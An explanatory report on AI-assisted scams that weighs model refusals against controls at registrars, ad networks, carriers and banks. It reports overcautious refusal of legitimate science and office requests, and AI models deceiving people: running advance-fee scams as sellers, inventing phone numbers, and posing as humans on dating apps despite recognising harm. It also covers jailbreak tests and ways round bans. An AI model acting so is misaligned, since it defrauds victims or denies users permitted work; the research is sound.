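# Stopping AI-Assisted Scams: Refusals Inside AI Models Compared with Controls at Registrars, Ad Networks, Phone Carriers and Payment Systems

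## How an AI-assisted scam works and where it can be stopped

In an AI-assisted scam, criminals use artificial intelligence for part of the deception, either to write or translate messages, to imitate a voice, or to make a video of someone saying things they never said. As in any other scam, they must also reach people, give them a way to respond, such as a website, and collect their money. They depend on businesses for all three steps, and those businesses sell the same services to everyone else.

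Defenses fall into two groups. A *model-layer defense* is a measure that the company making or hosting an AI model takes against misuse. It may be an account ban, a filter on what users type, or a *refusal*, in which the model declines a request because of its training or because a separate filter intervenes. A *distribution-layer defense* is a measure taken by a business that the scam passes through after its content is created, such as a domain registrar, an advertising network, a phone carrier or a payment firm.

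These businesses see different parts of a scam. An AI company can see the scammer writing but rarely learns who paid, while the bank that handles the payment rarely knows how the scammer's message was written. Most research on the distribution layer therefore covers all kinds of scams, whether or not they used AI.

### An invented scam, from script to cash-out

Suppose a gang in Southeast Asia wants to sell investments on a fake trading platform. The gang starts by making its content. One member uses a video tool and footage of a well-known fund manager to make a *deepfake*, a synthetic clip that imitates a real person. In the clip, the manager recommends a private investment group. Another has a chatbot write a biography for the "professor" who will lead the group, a month of market commentary, and answers to the doubts victims usually raise.

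The AI company could intervene at this point. It sees the prompts, the output and the account details. Sometimes it also sees both sides of a conversation. *Scam operations* (2025), a report by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes scammers pasting in a target's messages and asking for the next reply. The company does not see victims' payments. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that the company banned. OpenAI started investigating because WhatsApp sent it a lead, and it could estimate only that the operators may have dealt with hundreds of targets. No AI company sees the prompts if the gang uses its own computers to run an *open-weight model*, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and use without the maker's supervision.

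The gang next needs a website, and software for a fake exchange is cheap. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a trafficking survivor who had heard that a copy cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The gang then buys a domain name from a *registrar*, a company that sells names under endings such as .com or .top. A *registry* runs each ending. The registrar sees the name, the contact details the buyer typed in, the means of payment and any other names on the same account. It usually does not see the fake exchange, which sits on another company's server and may not exist yet when the name is sold.

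The deepfake now runs as an advertisement on a social network. The advertising network has the video, the link, the buyer's chosen audience and any complaints about the buyer's earlier advertisements. *Advertiser verification*, an identity check that an advertiser must pass before its advertisements run, also gives the network the buyer's name. The network may not act on this evidence. The Consumer Federation of America, in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Meta let suspicious advertisers collect up to 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before banning them. Scammers also use AI to try to get their advertisements past the network's checks. OpenAI found that one group, probably Nigerian, pointed ChatGPT to a platform's published terms and asked it to check draft advertisements for compliance.

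A retired surveyor clicks and joins a WhatsApp group where the other members, all of them part of the gang, are comparing profits. In a real case, OpenAI watched half a dozen accounts hold such a conversation, which the scammers had translated from Chinese in a single block. An "assistant" then phones to help the surveyor open an account. The phone carrier can see the calling number, the network that handed over the call and the pattern of other calls from that line, but it does not listen in. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so it has to rely on account behavior and user reports.

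The surveyor sends $20,000 by bank transfer to a *mule account*, one that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. In Britain this is called *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, because the victim is deceived into making the payment personally. Two banks could stop it. The surveyor's bank can see a long-standing customer sending an unusual sum to a new payee, while the mule's bank can see a recently opened account that receives money from strangers and is emptied within hours. Neither bank can see the group chat, and *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns that some scammers coach victims on what to tell the bank.

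The mule buys cryptocurrency at an exchange, which is often the last business to know a customer's name. The mule then forwards the cryptocurrency to an *unhosted wallet*, which no platform manages and whose owner no platform has to identify. Meanwhile, the fake exchange shows the surveyor a large profit. When he tries to withdraw it, the assistant asks for a tax payment first.

The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) against Morocoin Tech Corp. and six other companies describes a scheme very like this one. It alleges that deepfake advertisements drew Americans into WhatsApp clubs, each with its professor and assistant, and then to three fake exchanges, and that the operators took at least $14 million in about a year. They used at least 27 U.S. bank accounts, which suggests that losing any one of them would have disrupted the operation very little. Other parts of the operation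 were more concentrated. One person in Beijing paid to register three of the four clubs as companies, and money from all three exchanges passed through a single bank account. Investigators and regulators look for a *chokepoint*, a service that many scams need and few firms supply, so that closing it seriously disrupts scammers. Some investors handed cash to couriers who came to collect it, which is one way victims' money can bypass the banks' controls.

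### What AI adds

Scammers ran frauds like this before chatbots existed, using written scripts that workers copied and pasted. In most of the activity that OpenAI disrupted in 2025, scammers added AI to these methods to save time and reach more people.

Scammers most often use AI to write and translate text. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, in which scammers spend weeks building an attachment before they steer the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The team began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They gave it rough drafts to polish, had it translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and pasted in a victim's messages to get a reply.

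Scammers use cloned voices, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, to pose on calls as a relative in trouble or an executive ordering a payment. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to the fake-relative version, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

Scammers advertise the scheme with recorded deepfake video of a financier. Live face-swapping lets a worker appear on a short call as the person in the profile photographs. Such synthetic media was routine for at least three quarters of the 34 insiders.

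Automating conversation could change the scam business more than any other use of AI, because conversation takes most of the labor. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The team also ran a trial in which 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, one of them secretly an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app; 46% installed the agent's app and 18% installed the human's. The sample was small, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the result is weak evidence that an agent would persuade more people than a practiced criminal. It is better evidence that an agent can keep up the pretense of being human for a week, and the trial's agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet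 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Insiders had not seen the whole scam automated, and said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the model.

### How much of the loss involves AI

In 2025 the Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and $8.6 billion of the total.

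| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment) | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
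| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

The FBI assigns a crime type to only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints, so each type's share may be somewhat low.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it contains a reference to AI. The label does not establish that the scammers used AI, or that the victim would have kept the money if they had not. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, therefore misreads the $893 million when it calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling".

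Victims miss much of the AI use in scams. The FBI infers this from the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in total investment losses. The gap alone proves little, because it would also exist if most investment scams used no AI. The interviews are stronger evidence. If workers in the scam compounds polish their messages with ChatGPT every day, many people who lost money to them read AI-written text and had no reason to mention it.

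The label also covers scams that used AI only as a selling point. The Morocoin clubs sold trading tips that they said came from AI-generated "signals", which the SEC alleges was false. Morocoin's promoters also used deepfakes, so the label could still be accurate for a complaint about them. But a complaint about losing $50,000 to an "AI trading bot" counts as AI-related even if a person with a script did all the work. The FBI does not say how many of its 4,356 AI-related investment complaints involve scams that only claimed to use AI.

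The loss caused by AI is the difference between what victims lost and what the same scammers would have taken without it. A gang that translates with a chatbot might otherwise have hired a translator and robbed the same people. In that case, AI caused almost none of the loss, however much the gang used it. If a gang could not have worked in Portuguese without a chatbot, AI caused nearly all of its Brazilian victims' losses, but those victims may never mention AI when they report the scam. The loss caused by AI could therefore be well below or well above $893 million.

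Two other estimates are often cited, but neither settles the matter. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion after allowing for victims who never report. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, the same multiple the group finds for online crime as a whole. The adjustment corrects for underreporting but not for how loosely fraud is labeled AI-enabled. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for the rest, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. The company identified the first group through known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, Investment Executive reports, so a gang with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription could land in the comparison group. Large,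 well-funded gangs are also more likely to buy such tools, so the difference may be due as much to the gangs' size as to the tools.

### When a closed route sends fraud elsewhere

A control that works at one point may push scammers to another channel, place, tool or type of victim, which criminologists call *displacement*. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms, and scams can take all of them. A gang can change its method by swapping one chatbot for another, or bank transfers for cryptocurrency. It can also target a different kind of victim, move its compound across a border, wait out a crackdown, or take up another type of fraud. Changing the type of fraud seems to take very little effort, since the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 was running investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at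 the same time.

The opposite effect is a *diffusion of benefits*, in which a measure also reduces crime it didn't target. If an identity check on advertisers persuades a gang to give up a scheme, the scheme's fake websites and phone calls disappear too, even though nobody acted against them.

Both effects enter the sum that decides whether a control was worth having. The *gross reduction* is the fall in fraud in the channel that the control targets. The *net reduction* is what remains after subtracting the fraud that moved:

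net reduction = gross reduction − displaced fraud

Suppose banks introduce a check that cuts losses from transfers by $100 million, and scammers respond by sending victims to cryptocurrency exchanges, where losses rise by $50 million. The gross reduction is $100 million and the net reduction is $50 million. Any diffusion of benefits would add to the net reduction. The kind of harm matters as well as the amount. Guerette calls displacement "malign" when the displaced crime does more damage than before, for instance because it falls on more vulnerable people.

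Displacement is far from automatic. Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of the 572 instances where researchers had looked for it. They found diffusion of benefits in 27%. Displacement may be more common with fraud controls, because a scammer who switches to a new chatbot or domain name has much less to learn than a burglar who moves to a new district. It is also hard to measure, because the displaced losses appear in another company's accounts. A bank can calculate the gross reduction in fraud from its own losses, but calculating the net reduction also requires figures from the exchanges, card networks and other banks for the same months.

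## Refusals inside AI models: how they work and how often they hold

For refusals, even the gross reduction can't be measured, because an AI company never learns whether a request it refused would have cost anyone money. Researchers measure only how often models help with scams when asked.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model learns to write from large amounts of text, and nothing in that first stage stops it from writing a scam email. Its developer then trains it on examples of harmful requests until refusal becomes the most likely reply, but this doesn't give the model a rule it must follow. In a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that examines AI's dangers, compared the process to training a dog, because nobody can be sure how the dog will behave afterwards.

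Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail in one session and succeed in the next. Reuters reporters twice asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for an email to cheat older people out of their life savings. It refused the first time and complied a few minutes later. This randomness favors anyone who keeps asking. If a model complies with one request in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

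1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A compliance rate of 10% in a test therefore offers little protection against a patient scammer, unless the company also notices the repeated attempts.

Most large AI companies add filters around the model. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual sequence to Reuters. One set of filters checks the prompt before it reaches the model. The model then writes a reply or declines, and more filters check the reply before the user sees it. These filters are often *classifiers*, smaller models that sort text into categories such as "phishing" (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and "harmless".

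Developers can also give the model standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, which it processes before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the one Anthropic uses on its own website. The share of harmful responses therefore fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%. The test pooled 16 policy areas and seven languages, so the rate for fraud alone could be better or worse.

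A separate filter is useful because a model that can identify a scam may still write it. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) tested eight open-weight models without filters. The models detected up to 96% of phishing prompts when asked to classify them, but when given the same prompts as instructions, they still wrote the scams, in up to 98.5% of cases for phone scripts. The researchers then trained small classifiers to screen prompts before they reached the model, and the best was 98.27% accurate. That figure probably overstates how well the filter would handle scammers' real requests, which are likely to be messier than the 70,015 prompts in the study. Other language models wrote those prompts and supplied most of the labels.

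### Consent checks for cloned voices

A voice-cloning company can learn little about whether a request is a scam from the text it turns into speech, because a grandson's plea for money reads the same whether or not it is genuine. It can check whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, which is a more definite fact. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined how six products handled consent and found that four lacked basic safeguards.

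Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. IT Brew (2025) reported that they only asked customers to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to clone the voice. The testers easily made clones from publicly accessible audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, a check the testers also got past easily. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami described as the only safeguard among the six that was somewhat effective.

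The consent statement is harder to fake because a clip from social media will not contain the required words. But it only protects people from scammers who use Descript, and in early 2025 scammers could use a product with a tick-box instead. One company replied that it also screens customers and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, Biometric Update reported. Blocking famous voices could hinder fake celebrity endorsements, but it does not stop a scammer from cloning a son's voice from videos he posted online to deceive his family. Consumer Reports checked whether safeguards existed and whether they stopped its own staff, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many scams the safeguards prevented.

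### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Few researchers have followed a scam message from the prompt that produced it to the person who received it. Heiding and Lermen (2025) did so with Reuters in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

They began with six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's Chat v3.1. Each model received 40 requests for messages aimed at older people, ten of each of four kinds:

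- open requests for a phishing message
- requests that appealed to the user's professional authority
- requests for a deceptive message that did not mention any criminal purpose
- requests that told the model its safeguards were off

That made 240 trials. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies. It counted a reply as compliance if it contained a phishing message, even one labeled as being for education only.

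GPT-5 and Claude complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least seven of the ten requests (70%) of one or more kinds. With so few requests, the true rate behind a result of 70% could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%. The test is good evidence that these four models' refusals were unreliable, but it is too small to rank them.

GPT-5 also did not do as well in every setting. Reuters reporters had little trouble getting phishing emails from ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-5. They could rephrase a request and try again, as a scammer would, whereas the trials recorded one reply to each fixed prompt. Four of the six chatbots Reuters tested first refused to write fake messages from the US tax authority or large banks, but eventually wrote them.

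For the second part of the study, the reporters generated several dozen emails with five chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding recruited 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about email, and each received one to three of the messages. Of the 268 emails sent, 12 led to a click, each from a different person. Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks, Grok's three and Claude's one, while ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's drew none. The number of emails sent ranged from 22 for Claude to 91 for Meta AI, so the click counts do not show which chatbot writes the most persuasive scams.

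The study's headline figure is that 11% of the volunteers clicked, but the rate per email was 4.5%. The per-email rate is the one to compare with data from Proofpoint, a security company whose clients test their own employees with fake phishing emails. Carrier Management reports that 5.8% of the millions of test emails they sent in 2024 succeeded. Employees at work and retired volunteers differ in many ways, but the comparison gives no sign that the chatbots' emails were unusually persuasive.

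Heiding and Lermen's trial had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it cannot establish whether AI made the messages more effective. An earlier study of university students, led by Heiding, found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could do as well as human ones. If that holds for older people too, a refusal mostly slows a scammer down. It would prevent losses to the extent that the scammer then sends fewer messages, or worse ones in a language he writes badly.

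Choosing the best nine emails for the trial raised the click rate. Telling people that they were in a study about email, and sending them several messages within days, may have lowered it by making them more careful. The click rate also doesn't measure how many people would have lost money, because the volunteers who clicked landed on a page that explained the study, and nobody asked them for money.

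One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had gone further in a real scam. He told Reuters that he had entered his credit card details the previous Christmas after an email claimed he owed a delivery fee. His bank blocked the $200 charge. The block worked after he had been deceived, and it did not depend on who or what had written the email.

### Tests of newer models

The models in that study are now old, and companies can change a model's behavior quickly. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported its results to the company. Tests from late 2026 show that the problem remains, but in a different form.

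In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models, some well behind the current frontier, for fake login pages imitating Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the bank Wells Fargo. Only 38.7% of the pages that loaded could capture and store a password, and 61 people who compared pages with the originals rated their likeness at 2.02 out of 5 on average. Counting every compliant reply as a success for the scammer would therefore exaggerate the harm.

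Individual models varied widely around the average, however. Three of the strongest models produced working pages 71% to 90% of the time, compared with 58% for 64 ready-made phishing kits that criminals had used. "Uncensored" models, which people have modified to remove refusals, rarely exceeded 45%. Refusals matter most in the capable models, because a scammer who turns to a weaker one may get a page that does not work.

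In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tested whether models would run a scam themselves. Ten current models played the seller in a common marketplace fraud, in which the buyer pays a delivery fee in advance for a "free" item that never arrives. The instructions used no jailbreak and did not contain the word "scam". Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, from trusting to guarded, all played by a second copy of the same model.

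Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance. The models varied enormously:

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
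| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Outcomes of 120 conversations per model in Squire's test.*

Grok was the only model to refuse every time, though it had readily written phishing emails for Reuters in 2025. GPT never refused, though its 2025 version had been among the least compliant in Heiding and Lermen's trials. Both the model versions and the task had changed, so how a model handles requests for phishing emails doesn't reliably predict how it will behave as a seller.

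Squire's refusal rates are also misleading on their own. Claude Opus rarely refused, but in most conversations it dropped the demand for advance payment, so the buyer had no money at risk. GPT did this too, but only with the guarded buyer, who objected to paying strangers. This did not protect the trusting buyers, who needed protection most.

The 61% figure can't be used to estimate how many people would fall for the scam, because Squire's instructions told the buyers what would persuade them to pay and that they were in a simulation. The same model also played both sides, so a model that plays a suspicious buyer will look safer as a seller. Some sellers' reasoning mentioned that the exchange might be a test, which may have made them behave better than they would in a real scam. The results are stronger evidence of whether models will carry out the scam and how much it costs to run. Running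 both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents for each payment obtained, compared with a fee of $35 or $70. If models will hold these conversations at that price, the cost of labor no longer limits small scams of this kind.

### Whether a model has enough context to refuse

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that better training could not solve the problem. They wrote that a phishing email is an ordinary email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. Because a marketing department might want the same words, a model could be sure of refusing every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

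Their argument applies even if nobody can get around a model's refusals, because a scammer doesn't need to ask for anything the model should refuse. They conclude that the main defenses belong where criminals use the text, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think a company can detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account afterwards, since hundreds of requests give more evidence than a single request.

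Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thought this went too far. He replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He thinks choosing between them takes judgment about each case, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about the most common uses of AI in scams. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to polish and translate messages. A friendly message about someone's weekend contains nothing for a model to refuse, even if it is part of a romance scam. Users can also give a model false context. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

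But in many of the failed tests, the model had enough context to refuse. Meta AI wrote one of the emails in Heiding and Lermen's study after a request that openly stated the aim was to scam people. The models in Mishra and colleagues' study wrote phishing messages from prompts that they could correctly label as phishing. Better training or an added filter could prevent such failures, as O'Keefe's position implies. These fixes would stop careless scammers more often than careful ones, who have no reason to state their aim in the request.

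AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, make the dispute harder to settle. An agent that runs a whole conversation handles the pitch, the victim's doubts and the demand for money, so it has far more evidence of a scam than a model that writes one email. In 472 of Squire's conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages identified a possible scam. The seller then refused or warned the buyer in 194 of them, agreed to payment on delivery in 136, and still took the money in 133. Among conversations where the seller kept playing, buyers paid 48% of the time if it had identified the scam and 85% if its readable reasoning showed no sign of doing so. Context seems to help, though part of the gap reflects differences between models.

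Even these agents could not tell from their instructions that no furniture would be delivered, because an honest person giving furniture away could have written much the same ones. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included the words "I do intend to deliver", but the model could not deliver anything itself. Delivery depended entirely on an operator about whom it had almost no information. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for agents as well as for single emails.

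Claude Opus's behavior suggests that a model can guard against advance-fee scams by insisting on payment on delivery, without working out whether the seller it serves is honest. Payment on delivery costs an honest seller little and leaves a scammer with nothing. Squire recommends that models consider what the other person could lose as well as their own honesty. This approach works well for a delivery fee but is harder to apply to a fake investment, where the whole transaction is handing over money in advance.

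A model could also have refused some of the deception without knowing the operator's plans. When the guarded buyer asked for proof of identity, Kimi gave an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid every time. DeepSeek did the same in eight, and in one of them it described the number as fabricated in its reasoning. The instructions contained no phone number, so a model could have declined to make one up whether or not the seller was honest.

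An agent's wider view may not lead it to refuse if its operator controls what it sees. Outside testers working on cybersecurity for Anthropic got some usable results from Claude Fable 5.1 while hiding their overall aim from it. *ScamAgents* (2025) reports that three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3, refused less often when an agent spread a scam over many turns than when a single prompt asked for it.

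### What refusals cost legitimate users

Any filter strict enough to stop scammers also blocks some legitimate requests. Mishra and colleagues used open-weight models to label prompts, and the models wrongly flagged between 5% and 26% of the legitimate ones as phishing. Many of these were questions about defending against fraud, such as how to recognize a web address that imitates Amazon's. A bank employee preparing a warning for customers would ask similar questions.

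The problem grows when scams are a small share of requests. If one in 1,000 requests for an email comes from a scammer, and a filter correctly sorts 98% of both scam and honest requests, then out of a million requests:

- it blocks 980 of the 1,000 scam requests
- it also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 honest ones

About 95% of the blocked requests would be honest, even though the filter is roughly as accurate as the best one in *GuardPhish*. Half of the prompts in that collection were phishing, so accuracy measured on it is a poor guide to how many innocent users a filter would block in ordinary use. A company can set the filter to block fewer requests, but the filter will miss more scams.

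Researchers have measured excessive refusals more thoroughly in science than in fraud. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology requests, found that three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of AI agents because its filters mistook science questions for dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. Ordinary users met these filters much less often. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed that over 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to a different model, which took the place of an outright refusal.

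Fraud filters would probably affect a different group of users than biology filters do. Few people ask a chatbot about dangerous viruses, while millions ask it for fundraising letters, sales emails and payment reminders, all of which resemble common scams. A fraud filter as sensitive as the biology filters would interrupt a lot of ordinary office work.

Better training can reduce the trade-off, though progress has been uneven. In Anthropic's test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with the website's system prompt, which cut harmful responses by about 90%. Anthropic chose the test requests and ran them without the additional filters it uses in its products, so the figures exclude any refusals those filters cause. By contrast, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor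 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Commercial pressure pushes companies toward leniency. A user who meets a needless refusal can switch to a competitor's chatbot in seconds, as can a scammer who is refused. The company loses when a legitimate user leaves, but the victims of a scam it fails to stop are usually not its customers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

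## What scammers do when an AI company refuses or bans them

A scammer can rephrase a request that the model refuses, but a banned scammer has to open another account, switch to another model or go back to working by hand. A ban prevents fraud only if those alternatives are slower, more expensive or less convincing.

### How companies find scam operations

Filters that check one conversation at a time miss some of the costliest scams. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular filters (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API). The conversations appeared friendly, and the filters flagged none of them.

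AI companies therefore also look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. Anthropic (2025) described using classifiers to screen prompts and replies, and tools that summarize large numbers of conversations to help investigators find misuse. After finding one account, investigators can trace others that share its infrastructure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a surveillance operation in which this method revealed a second group of accounts. Google likewise combines classifiers, protections inside its Gemini models and account bans.

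Scammers also reveal themselves by using chatbots for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang whose members had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned and the sum they still hoped to take. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. A gang that did its bookkeeping elsewhere would be harder to find, so careless operations are probably overrepresented in the published cases.

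The companies count bans. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of every kind, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since 2024, not all of them scams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Neither figure estimates how much fraud was prevented. Account totals are especially hard to interpret because one operation can hold thousands of accounts. For example, Anthropic found that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a single pool to copy Claude's abilities.

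### Three frauds that used mainstream models

The gang with the daily reports very likely worked from Cambodia and targeted young Indonesian men with a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis. Its workers used ChatGPT to write social media ads and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The gang ran it on OpenAI's models through an *API*, a connection that lets software use a model automatically. The chatbot sent the men to Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions".

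OpenAI banned the accounts but did not report what the gang did next. It also could not verify the gang's apparent earnings of thousands of dollars a day. It judged that the targeted advertisements had been a key driver of engagement, and that distribution matters to a scam's success however much AI the scammers use. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and calls its own evidence fragmentary, but the men would not have reached the chatbot without the advertisements.

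Anthropic found a larger operation in April 2026. A Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting on a service that advertised itself as fully human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, roughly 90 per person. About one profile in four belonged to a real gig worker, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to make them less suspicious.

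The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, its reasoning identified the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it still stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and alerted Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio used. Anthropic did not report whether the apps kept running on another model.

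More is known about what happened after a third case, because people outside the AI company could count the scammers' websites. Outsider, a group based in China, sells phishing kits, which are software for building fake websites that collect passwords and card details. Google alleges in a legal complaint, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*, that the group encouraged customers to write the code for these sites with Gemini and other AI tools. Google announced the lawsuit in June 2026 in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*. The FBI then seized the group's main servers and thousands of its domain names.

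Within a month of the lawsuit, the security company Group-IB found more than 700 new phishing pages. The figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* suggest a steep fall, although the article presents the new pages as survival. Group-IB had counted more than 100,000 pages between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 17,000 a month, so 700 would be a drop of 96%. Elsewhere, the article describes the 700 as domains, for which the earlier total was just over 10,000. If that total also covers six months, the drop is about 58%.

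Either figure is a gross reduction, since it would not count customers who moved to a rival kit. Group-IB may also have missed some new pages. The fall followed the seizure of servers and domains, so it is weak evidence of what banning the scammers from Gemini would have achieved. The size of the losses is also uncertain. CyberScoop reported an official estimate of $1.9 billion, while Google's announcement put them "in the millions".

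### How quickly banned users return

The best evidence on what happens after a ban comes from cases other than scams. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

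These users had more money and technical skill than most scam gangs, but a gang can buy the same help. Resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to them and deal with most of the consequences when an account is banned. The dating-app studio got access to Claude through such resellers.

Criminals also steal legitimate customers' *API keys*, the codes that let software use an AI service on a customer's account. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, the thieves used a stolen key for about three weeks.

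An AI company rarely learns what a user does after a refusal, but OpenAI did in one case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Strong safeguards can still force people onto weaker models. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. It gave up on Fable when the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Switching models like this would hurt a scammer only if the weaker model did the job noticeably worse.

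### Switching to another model

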